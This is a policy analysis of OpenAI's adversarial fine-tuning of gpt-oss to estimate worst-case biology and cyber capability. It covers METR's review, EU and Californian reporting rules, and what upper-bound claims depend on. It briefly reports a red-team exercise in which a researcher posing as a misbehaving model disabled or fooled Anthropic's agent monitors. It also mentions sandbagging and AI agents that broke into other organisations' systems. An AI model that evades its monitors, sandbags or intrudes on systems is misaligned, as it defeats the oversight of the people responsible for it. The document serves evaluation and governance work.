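| Further checks on ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in published protocols | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Biology training data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Plots of how scores change with more computation at the time of answering, for biology and cybersecurity | Published such plots for one biology test and for the hacking challenges | Implemented |
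| Assumptions about the compute, expertise and data of poorly resourced attackers | Described an attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Refusal rates before and after training, with refusals separated from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with anti-refusal training only, and described that training | Implemented |
| Clear criteria for High capability, with reasons for them and for using ProtocolQA | Gave a reason for using ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria | Partly addressed |

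The additional training data was the most valuable change. METR thought ProtocolQA especially important to the High rating because it was the only test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts. Without training data for that skill, OpenAI could have reported that gpt-oss fell short on ProtocolQA after training it mainly on other things. Wallace and colleagues trace the new dataset to their own early experiments, while METR and the model card describe it as a response to the review. Both accounts may be right. Either way, the model's failure to reach the expert baseline is more informative because OpenAI had trained it for the task.

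OpenAI also says the review led it to add TroubleshootingBench and update an outdated virology test. It reran o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked to make the comparison between the two models consistent.

Some of the other responses did less than the word "implemented" suggests. METR had asked about poorly resourced attackers, but Wallace and colleagues describe one with a budget of perhaps seven figures. An outside expert also recommended verifying that the fine-tuning was performing as well as it could. The upper-bound claim depends largely on this, but OpenAI responded by consulting its own researchers rather than outsiders.

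The cost estimates that OpenAI left for follow-up haven't come to light, more than a year after the release.

### The advice OpenAI rejected

OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent and gave its reasons in the model card. Those recommendations presumably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests.

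One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in every test, not just in a few experiments. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this and expected little from doing more. This was only a prediction, though OpenAI's cybersecurity experiments gave it some support.

Another reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it measured something the others didn't. METR had wanted more work on ProtocolQA, so the experts disagreed about the test on which the biology conclusion largely depended. If OpenAI had said only that outside experts had reviewed the method, readers wouldn't have known about this disagreement.

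The third concerned attackers who combine models. A person could use a strong closed model for every step it agrees to help with, then turn to gpt-oss for the steps it refuses. The reviewer proposed estimating how well this combination would do. OpenAI answered that the calculation would reveal little, because nearly all the test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and closed models rarely refused them. That is a sound reason to skip the calculation, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. It also reveals a weakness in the tests, since an attacker's real questions would be the kind that closed models refuse.

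The model card doesn't describe the other eight recommendations that OpenAI declined. METR reports that OpenAI explained its decisions on METR's own proposals, so the reviewers know more than the public about what OpenAI left undone. How much this matters depends on what the eight recommendations were, though reviewers hadn't marked them as urgent.

### Thresholds that only OpenAI knows

During the review, METR asked OpenAI about its criteria for High capability, including which of the expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions through "a holistic process". When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

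Pre-registering a threshold means writing down, before running a test, what result would count as dangerous. Other sciences adopted the practice because researchers who already know their results can easily adjust the standard to fit them, sometimes without noticing. Pre-registration works when someone else can compare the earlier document with the later conclusion. A company that keeps the document private may gain some internal discipline, but outsiders have to trust the company about both the threshold and the result.

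The usual defence of confidential review, that experts can see what the public can't, doesn't apply here either. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but on this point it was in the same position as everyone else. OpenAI had asked METR to consider only whether its reasons for its thresholds were clear, and METR wasn't trying to judge whether they were valid.

OpenAI did give an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench in the model card, but it didn't say how it would combine the results of the different tests. The GPT-6 Astra card gives numerical thresholds, so whatever reason there was for secrecy in 2025 evidently didn't last.

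Under STREAM, a developer can earn full credit by registering its interpretation with a credible third party instead of publishing it. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company tells the British and American government institutes in advance that any three of five specified findings would raise its risk rating. The company may change its mind later if it discloses that it has done so. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests come in, and suggests regularly updating the public or the reviewers before any test that uses the new thresholds. The gpt-oss assessment illustrates this difficulty, since OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench to it partly because of the review.

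### Who controlled the published verdict

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its public statement to OpenAI for review and approval. METR reports that the review didn't alter its conclusions, but it did lead to one material cut. In the passage about the criteria for High, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential.

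METR deserves credit for disclosing the cut, and the request may have been routine. But the cut affected the one urgent item that still concerned METR. Readers can't tell whether the two versions differed only in wording or whether OpenAI had removed something specific about its thresholds.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which it calls illustrative. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve any publication in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the assessor must protect as long as they remain secret. If OpenAI counted a training budget as a trade secret, a reviewer who had seen it might never be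 free to reveal it.

Money is a smaller concern. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the findings. Access is probably the stronger incentive, since a reviewer who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Still, a review under these conditions can be critical. METR wrote that OpenAI hadn't justified its danger criteria, and OpenAI approved the text.

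METR's statement says which of its suggestions OpenAI took up, but not that the fine-tuning was thorough enough to support an upper bound, or that a determined outsider couldn't do better. OpenAI nevertheless describes the exercise as "methodological confirmation", which overstates what METR signed up to, and says it was more productive to have the assessors concentrate on confirming its claims. The review is good evidence that three competent critics found weaknesses in the plan and that OpenAI fixed about half of what they pointed out, including most of what they thought urgent. But it is weak evidence about how close the final run came to the model's limit, because nobody outside OpenAI repeated the run or has said publicly that they examined its budget and score curves.

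### Reviews since gpt-oss

In November 2025, OpenAI said it hoped to use methodology reviews in other cases where it wasn't practical for outsiders to run a test themselves. Confidential reviewing has grown since then, though mostly on other subjects. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR had published an account of how it protects confidential information and had helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum. By December 2026, METR had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and had assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

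Some of this work went much deeper than an hour of questions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The report adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A reviewer who only read a draft paper about the monitors would probably have missed both findings. The same approach would suit an elicitation run. A reviewer could sit with the team, watch the score curve develop, and ask for another week of training if it was still rising.

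There is no known review of elicitation fine-tuning from 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but neither was a review of that kind. There may have been little to review, since the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra describe no training in dangerous skills.

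## What European and American rules require developers to report

When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, the company chose the reviewers, limited what they could recommend and approved METR's statement before it came out. A regulator can demand the training budget and score curves without the developer's permission, keep them secret if they would help an attacker or a competitor, and fine a developer that refuses or lies. Regulators are therefore well suited to receive important details that seem too sensitive to publish and that shouldn't be left to reviewers the company chooses.

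The European Union has the most extensive rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed, the Act is vague about how to do this. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

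### The Model Report

The Code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to write a Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must contain every test result relevant to understanding the model's risks, and describe how the developer ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

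Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state its safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For an upper-bound claim, one such condition might be the publication of a much better biology dataset. If a listed condition occurs, the developer must update the report. For closed models, this partly solves the problem of elicitation results going out of date.

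These reporting duties don't mention elicitation fine-tuning by name. The developer must give a high-level description of the "training method and data" for the model itself. A training run done for a test falls under a different requirement, to describe how the model "was elicited", and the Code sets no minimum level of detail for that description.

### The standard for elicitation

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The appendix lists fine-tuning as an example, along with scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering. Developers must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in their own risk scenarios.

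The last requirement closely resembles what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation. If the attackers in a scenario can fine-tune the model, the developer has to elicit at least as much capability as they could. For an open-weight model, the developer probably can't do this without training. For a closed model, whether it needs to train depends on whether the scenario includes stolen weights or a fine-tuning service. The developer writes the scenarios, so it has a good deal of control over how much elicitation it must do.

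The Code's security rules define a typical outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code has no similar definition for attackers who modify a model once they have it. Adding one would give developers a minimum effort to match, and it would be clearer than the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's paper.

Appendix 3.4 requires "adequate compute budgets" for evaluation teams, enough for long runs and repeats. The Model Report must describe the resources those teams received. A developer could report the training budget in GPU-hours, but could also write only that the teams had generous computing resources.

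The Code is more exact about time, suggesting that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, including those by outside evaluators. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably including weekends, which would look short if OpenAI relied on that access to meet this part of the Code.

The Code does not require a stopping rule, though signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. Ending a run while the score was still rising would arguably be such a decision, but the AI Office would have to know to ask about it.

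The Code is more specific about anti-refusal training than about domain training. It tells developers to give evaluation teams the model version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version", if one exists. It also tells them to provide engineering support to fix refusals that artificially lower scores. A developer that removed refusals but did no biology training could cite this wording in its defence, while a critic who wanted the biology training would have to argue about what "state-of-the-art" means.

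Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers must keep. For systemic-risk models, this includes, where applicable, a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The phrase probably refers to how a developer prepared the model it sells, though the AI Office could try to interpret it as covering training done for a test.

### Outside evaluators, secrecy and the public

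Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent outside evaluations as well as the developer's own tests. It exempts models that are no riskier than one already assessed, and developers that searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators can't depend on the developer financially. The developer must give them adequate access, which may include gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust a model) and relevant training data. The Code doesn't expressly entitle them to fine-tune the model themselves.

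After release, signatories must normally give some independent evaluators free access to the helpful-only version, if there is one, and usually may not block or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's agreements with assessors, by contrast, require them to get its written approval before publishing anything.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It must keep the contents confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. A developer can therefore cite trade secrecy to withhold a training budget from everyone except the regulator.

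The public gets a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET thought the chapter went far beyond what companies were then doing about risk, but criticised this part for greatly reducing outside scrutiny.

| Rule | Is elicitation fine-tuning named? | Its data | Its training budget | Its stopping rule |
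|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | No; the developer must describe how it elicited the model | Not named | Not named; resources given to evaluation teams | Not named |
| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Yes, as an example | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Evaluation teams (Appendix 3.4) | No | Not named; teams get "relevant training data" | "Adequate compute budgets" for evaluation | Not named |
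| Outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | No | As for evaluation teams | As for evaluation teams | Not named |
| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | No | Not named | Not named | Not named |

### Who has signed and what the AI Office has asked

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the chapter relevant here. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not listed. Neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make the Chinese open-weight models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

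The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the AI Office's main powers as demanding documents under Article 91, running its own evaluations under Article 92 and requiring corrective measures under Article 93. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

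The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include model evaluation. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September.

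OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the office was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

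These accounts describe the questions only by topic, so it is unclear whether the AI Office asked about methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities. But the office did decide that voluntary documents weren't enough, which is encouraging for people who want more detail because it shows that the office is willing to ask a developer for more information.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The gap is more serious for models that a company uses internally and never sells. It matters less for a version that a developer fine-tunes to be dangerous and keeps in-house, because the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model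 it covers, and an elicitation run is evidence about a model the developer plans to release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that total includes computing used for later fine-tuning. The statute mentions fine-tuning only to determine which models it covers.

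A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model of this size. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the developer to describe its elicitation or to disclose the data, budget or stopping rule of a training run. A system card can serve as the transparency report. The cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra, both published while the law was in force, don't describe any training in dangerous skills.

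The state government learns little more than the public does. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, but they don't have to file a fuller version of the transparency report. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, and must keep the redacted information for five years. This rule doesn't require a developer to keep a score curve that it never put in the report.

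SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could cover a claim that a test score is an upper bound on a model's capability. If a developer made that claim after stopping fine-tuning while the score was still rising, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but would first have to find out that the developer had stopped early. An employee might reveal this, since the law protects staff who report catastrophic dangers. The European AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

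New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep, though not necessarily publish, records of their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". For a fine-tuning run, that would presumably have included the dataset, the settings and the point at which training ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, which has no such requirement. The agreed version gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

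At the federal level, a 2023 order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, including tests related to biological weapons. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft legislation that would override many of them, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

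OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only model whose elicitation fine-tuning the company has described at length, probably fell below both the European and Californian thresholds. OpenAI reported that training the larger version took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, so the total was at most about 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the Californian one. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, and it might also count other computing, such as that used to generate training data. But both laws cover models mainly according to how much computing went into training them, not whether their weights are public.

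### What a regulator can do that a private reviewer can't

Developers can withdraw access that they give voluntarily. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Both decisions may have been made in good faith, but Martino Lena argues that public safety shouldn't depend on what a company decides.

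Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access through "appropriate technical means". That access might let a second team continue a developer's elicitation run and see whether the score rises, which no reviewer did for gpt-oss. The Commission hasn't announced such an evaluation.

The AI Office can also compare companies, because it receives Model Reports from all the signatories. It could notice, for example, that one company used a hundred times as much computing as another before making the same claim. A private reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement with one developer can't tell that developer's rivals how much computing it used for training.

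Outside evaluators may later get closer access. The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, an arrangement that gives outside experts employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be free to publish and whether their reports should indicate when a redaction affects the conclusions.

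### How the detail could still go missing

All this takes skilled people, and the AI Office doesn't have many. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because someone who can judge a reinforcement-learning run can usually earn far more at the company that did it. In its first months, the unit has probably focused mostly on the agent break-ins, which were real events and more urgent than a hypothetical attacker.

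A drawback of secrecy is that outside specialists and rival companies' safety teams won't see the full Model Report. If the AI Office reads a report and raises no objection, outsiders can't tell whether it examined the elicitation closely or not at all. The Code doesn't require the office to publish anything like the attestation that private reviewers are meant to provide under STREAM.

The Code's general wording may be the hardest problem to solve. Martino Lena argues that the Code identifies the stages at which developers must explain themselves but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. She says developers make judgements, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as judgements. Another of her examples is OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes. She finds that choice defensible but thinks readers could mistake it for a purely technical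 matter.

She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such judgements. Developers would have to state and justify their choice at each point, and the regulator could compare their answers. If ending an elicitation run were on the list, every signatory would have to give its stopping rule. But the list wouldn't set a standard for a good answer, so a developer could comply by writing that it stopped training because the release date had arrived.

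## Whether the published detail is enough to test an upper-bound claim

A developer could admit that it ended an elicitation run because the release date had arrived, and still claim an upper bound. The admission would satisfy a disclosure rule without helping anyone judge the claim. People disagree about whether OpenAI published enough on gpt-oss, partly because they have different claims in mind. The published detail supports fairly well the claim that gpt-oss adds little to the dangers other open models already pose, but it is not enough to test the claim that nobody could realistically train gpt-oss to be dangerous.

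### The claim and its premises

Suppose an attacker picks a dataset *D*, a training budget *B* and a method *M*, and the fine-tuned model then scores *S(D, B, M)* on a dangerous-capability test. Let *A* be the set of all combinations within a realistic attacker's reach, and let τ be the score that counts as dangerous. The upper-bound claim is:

S(D, B, M) < τ for every combination (D, B, M) in A

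No developer can try every combination. It tries one or a few and reports the best score, *S₀*. If attackers could repeat that training, they could get at least S₀, but the claim is about the most they could get. Let ε be the number of points that the best-placed attacker could add to the developer's score. The claim is true if:

S₀ + ε < τ

Nobody can measure ε directly, so the developer has to argue that it is small. The argument needs three premises:

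- **Resources.** The developer's data, compute and skill matched or exceeded the attacker's.
- **Stopping.** Training didn't end while the score was still rising.
- **Threshold.** Readers know τ, and therefore how small ε has to be.

The test also has to be a good stand-in for the real danger, which no amount of detail about training can establish.

If a premise fails, the claim may still be true, but the run no longer supports it. A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. An attacker with ten times the developer's compute gains little if the score went flat early in the run, unless the attacker also has better data. If the model finished 40 points below the threshold, readers need only a rough idea of the compute budget. They need precise figures when the margin is small or unknown, as it usually is in the gpt-oss record.

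### What OpenAI actually claimed

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI asks whether "adversarial actors" could fine-tune the model to reach High. It reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that, "even with robust fine-tuning", the model "did not reach High capability". That conclusion is based on the fine-tuning OpenAI did. To extend it to everything attackers could do, a reader has to accept the premises about resources and stopping.

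OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity results are probably "lower bounds". Better elicitation could raise its biology scores too, and OpenAI presumably didn't mean to exempt the biology tests, since it introduces the warning with "As always". The warning doesn't strictly conflict with OpenAI's aim of testing "upper-bound capabilities" in biology, because OpenAI may not have achieved that aim.

Wallace and colleagues use "upper bound" in two further ways. In a footnote, they apply it to the help a novice could get. Elsewhere, they call a helpful-only version of o3 an "upper-bound proxy" for what someone could extract from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Neither use describes a limit on what an expert attacker with a large budget could do, which is the case they set out to simulate. A reader who remembers only the words "upper bound" could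 easily think OpenAI made a stronger claim than it did.

### Compute

The attacker's seven-figure budget buys more or less computing time depending on the rental price. An assumed price of $2 an hour may be too low, since *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) puts eight hours on an H100 chip at just under $36, or about $4.50 an hour. The table compares the hours the budget would buy at each price with the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI originally used to train gpt-oss-120b.

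| Attacker's budget | Hours at $2 | Share of original training | Hours at $4.50 | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 500,000 | 24% | 222,000 | 11% |
| Just under $10 million | 5 million | 238% | 2.2 million | 106% |

OpenAI is very unlikely to have matched an attacker at the top of the range, because it would have had to use more computing time on a safety test than it used to make the model. It could conceivably have matched an attacker with $1 million, though that would still have been an unusually large test. If the biology run took 20,000 hours, a figure invented for illustration, it would have cost between $40,000 and $90,000, and an attacker with $1 million could have trained for 11 to 25 times as long. Wallace and colleagues don't report what they spent, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

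More compute doesn't guarantee a much more dangerous model, and a small amount can have a large effect. *Dynamic Risk Assessments* compares ways for an attacker to spend a fixed compute budget on a hacking agent, either by improving the agent in advance or by letting it do more work on each task. With less than $36 of compute, the best method raised performance on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40 percent. The largest gains came in settings where the attacker can start over after a failure.

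The study also found that making simple refinements to the prompt could work better than repeating the same attempt. This weakens OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges. The estimate assumes that an attacker keeps trying in the same way, but a real attacker would probably change the prompt after a few failures.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about the compute a model uses while working on a task. The summary of its study *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps on this compute changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the field appears to move. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute wants readers always to interpret estimates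 of cyber risk in light of the compute budget behind them. It also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The same reasoning applies to the compute a developer uses for training before a test.

Some companies do publish figures of this kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the ordinary reinforcement learning used to train the company's first open-weight model. The run used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If the chips ran continuously, that is about 7 million chip-hours. Reflection AI has trade secrets to protect too, but it had a reason to publish because it believes the run was among the largest by any open lab. A developer whose elicitation run was small has a reason to withhold these figures.

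### Data, skill and luck

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who can "collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities", but they don't specify how much data or of what quality. The budget they suggest is for GPU-hours, so it doesn't cover paying specialists to write problems. The upper-bound claim is supposed to hold for every dataset the attacker could collect, but readers can't tell which datasets those are.

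Part of OpenAI's own biology data can be counted. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. The biology part of GPQA adds at most about a hundred, and the cloning problems in LAB-Bench add a few dozen. If the team used these sets whole, it had at least about 1,700 public questions, plus those in BioLP-bench. Most are multiple-choice questions that test knowledge.

That minimum gives readers little information about protocol debugging, the skill that mattered most. The synthetic set of faulty protocols could have had 200 examples or 200,000. Its quality is also uncertain, because o3 inserted the errors and scored below the experts at finding such errors. The errors it inserted may be easier to find than those scientists remember from their own failed experiments, or different in kind.

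The cybersecurity data is easier to judge, and a later experiment suggests that its content was a serious limitation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 competition challenges and saw no clear improvement. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes training data built from publicly recorded flaws in real software, with answers that a computer can test. Fine-tuning Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on this data produced OpenAegis. With one attempt and an hour per task, OpenAegis solved 58.1 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws. That was 28.5 percentage points more than the original model.

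CyberFactory started from Qwen 3.5 rather than gpt-oss, had a stronger teacher model demonstrate solutions, and measured success on a single attempt, whereas OpenAI allowed 12. Gains from training often look smaller when a model gets many tries. Qwen 3.5 may also have had more room to improve at security than gpt-oss. Still, CyberFactory's result is a good reason not to conclude from OpenAI's flat result that cybersecurity training doesn't work.

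OpenAI's advantage in skill is more convincing, since few attackers could match its training software. But Redwood Research describes the assessment of human-bounding elicitation as "a comparison of labor and skills", and the amount of labour is unknown because the paper doesn't report how long its five authors worked on it. Ryan Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for "low/moderate effort elicitation", by which he meant that it hadn't done much research into better ways of eliciting biological ability. He was uncertain about the quality of the elicitation and can't resolve that uncertainty from the paper.

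The word "every" in the claim also includes lucky runs. Two runs with the same data and settings can end with different scores. If the scores of such runs had a standard deviation of 3 points (again an invented figure), the best of 100 runs would probably land about 7.5 points above the average. A developer that does one careful run is likely to get a score near the average, while the public finds out about the best result among all the outsiders who tried. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much their results varied from run to run.

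### Whether training stopped too early

An invented example shows why the end of the score curve matters so much. A run ends with the model at 40 percent on a test where 54 percent would be dangerous. The number of further doublings of the training needed to cross the threshold is roughly:

n = (54 − 40) / g

Here *g* is the number of points that the last doubling added. If it added 5 points, the attacker would need about three more doublings, or eight times the original training. If it added half a point, the attacker would need 28 doublings, or about 268 million times the original training. If the developer spent $100,000, the attacker would spend $800,000 in the first case and about $27 trillion in the second. The developer could report the same final score, data and budget in both cases.

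The calculation assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the score. Usually the gains shrink, which would make the attacker's task harder. But scores can jump, for instance when a model stops refusing or learns to use a tool properly. A flat curve is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that more of the same training won't help.

The paper's one training chart for biology doesn't cover protocol debugging. Its horizontal axis is linear in the number of steps, so if it starts at zero, the right-hand half of the chart shows the last doubling, and a reader can measure *g* without knowing how many steps there were. OpenAI could have published the same kind of chart for ProtocolQA without revealing its computing costs or anything useful to an attacker.

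Such a chart would also need error margins. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a gain of 5 percentage points is about five questions, and half a percentage point is about half a question. With one attempt per question, chance alone could hide whether the curve is still climbing or has flattened. OpenAI would have to average many attempts at each point on the curve.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used early stopping on Cybench, which has only 40 challenges according to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). Wallace and colleagues dropped a few that overlapped with their other sets, so each remaining challenge changes the score by more than 2.5 percentage points. The team could have mistaken small random variation for a plateau and stopped training too soon. Readers can't check this without the curve of Cybench scores during training.

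*CTF-Dojo* describes academic training runs on three sizes of the Qwen3 model and gives the amount of training data, the main settings and the training length of two passes through the data. A fixed length is a stopping rule, and anyone can check whether the team kept to it. It doesn't show that the models had stopped improving, but the researchers only wanted strong baselines for later work to beat. OpenAI wanted to support an upper-bound claim, which requires more evidence, but it published less about its biology run.

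Reflection AI also found that Beam's capabilities kept improving as the company added compute for reinforcement learning, "with no sign of a plateau". Beam is a different and much larger model, trained on a broad range of tasks at a cost that would probably exceed any seven-figure budget. But the finding bears on how Wallace and colleagues explained OpenAI's cybersecurity results. They thought extensive earlier training had left little room to improve the general abilities behind most failures. Beam's training concentrated on long tasks with tools, and its results suggest that there may be more room than they thought, at least for someone willing to train broadly and not just on hacking.

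### Where the threshold lies

OpenAI didn't share its full criteria for High even with its reviewers, so a reader has to guess how it combined the test results. The guess matters because the model card adds a virology test to the paper's four internal biology tests, and every model beat the average human score of 40 percent on it.

If a model counted as High when it beat the human baseline on most of the five tests, the rating of the fine-tuned gpt-oss would depend on which baseline was used for the tacit-knowledge test. The model passes on virology and the long-form questions but fails both protocol-debugging tests. On tacit knowledge it beats the 80th-percentile expert, which would give it a third pass and a High rating, but it does not beat the consensus baseline, which would leave it with two passes and a lower rating.

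OpenAI's real rule may be stricter. It calls ProtocolQA "a required component of the assessment" in its list of changes made after the outside review. If this means that a model can't be High without passing ProtocolQA, the biology claim depends on one test with a human baseline of 54 percent and would be fairly easy to examine. But the phrase may mean only that OpenAI has to run the test.

Comparisons with other models narrow the range a little. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. The threshold might therefore lie between those two models. But OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High only as a precaution, so ChatGPT agent may not have crossed the threshold.

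The only threshold for protocol debugging that OpenAI stated clearly, 36.4 percent on TroubleshootingBench, is imprecise. It is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends largely on the third- and fourth-best scores. The models answered 52 questions, so a score near the threshold has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. An upper-bound argument based on this test would need the model to score far below the threshold.

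Wallace and colleagues treat poor results on their cybersecurity exercises as "a strong indicator" that a model lacks key skills, but they don't treat good results as proof that it is High. This is sensible, and the zero scores in the simulated networks are the best evidence in the paper that gpt-oss was far from High. They are weaker evidence about how much further training it would take to get there, because a model can get closer and still score zero.

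### How the experiment does against the British protocol

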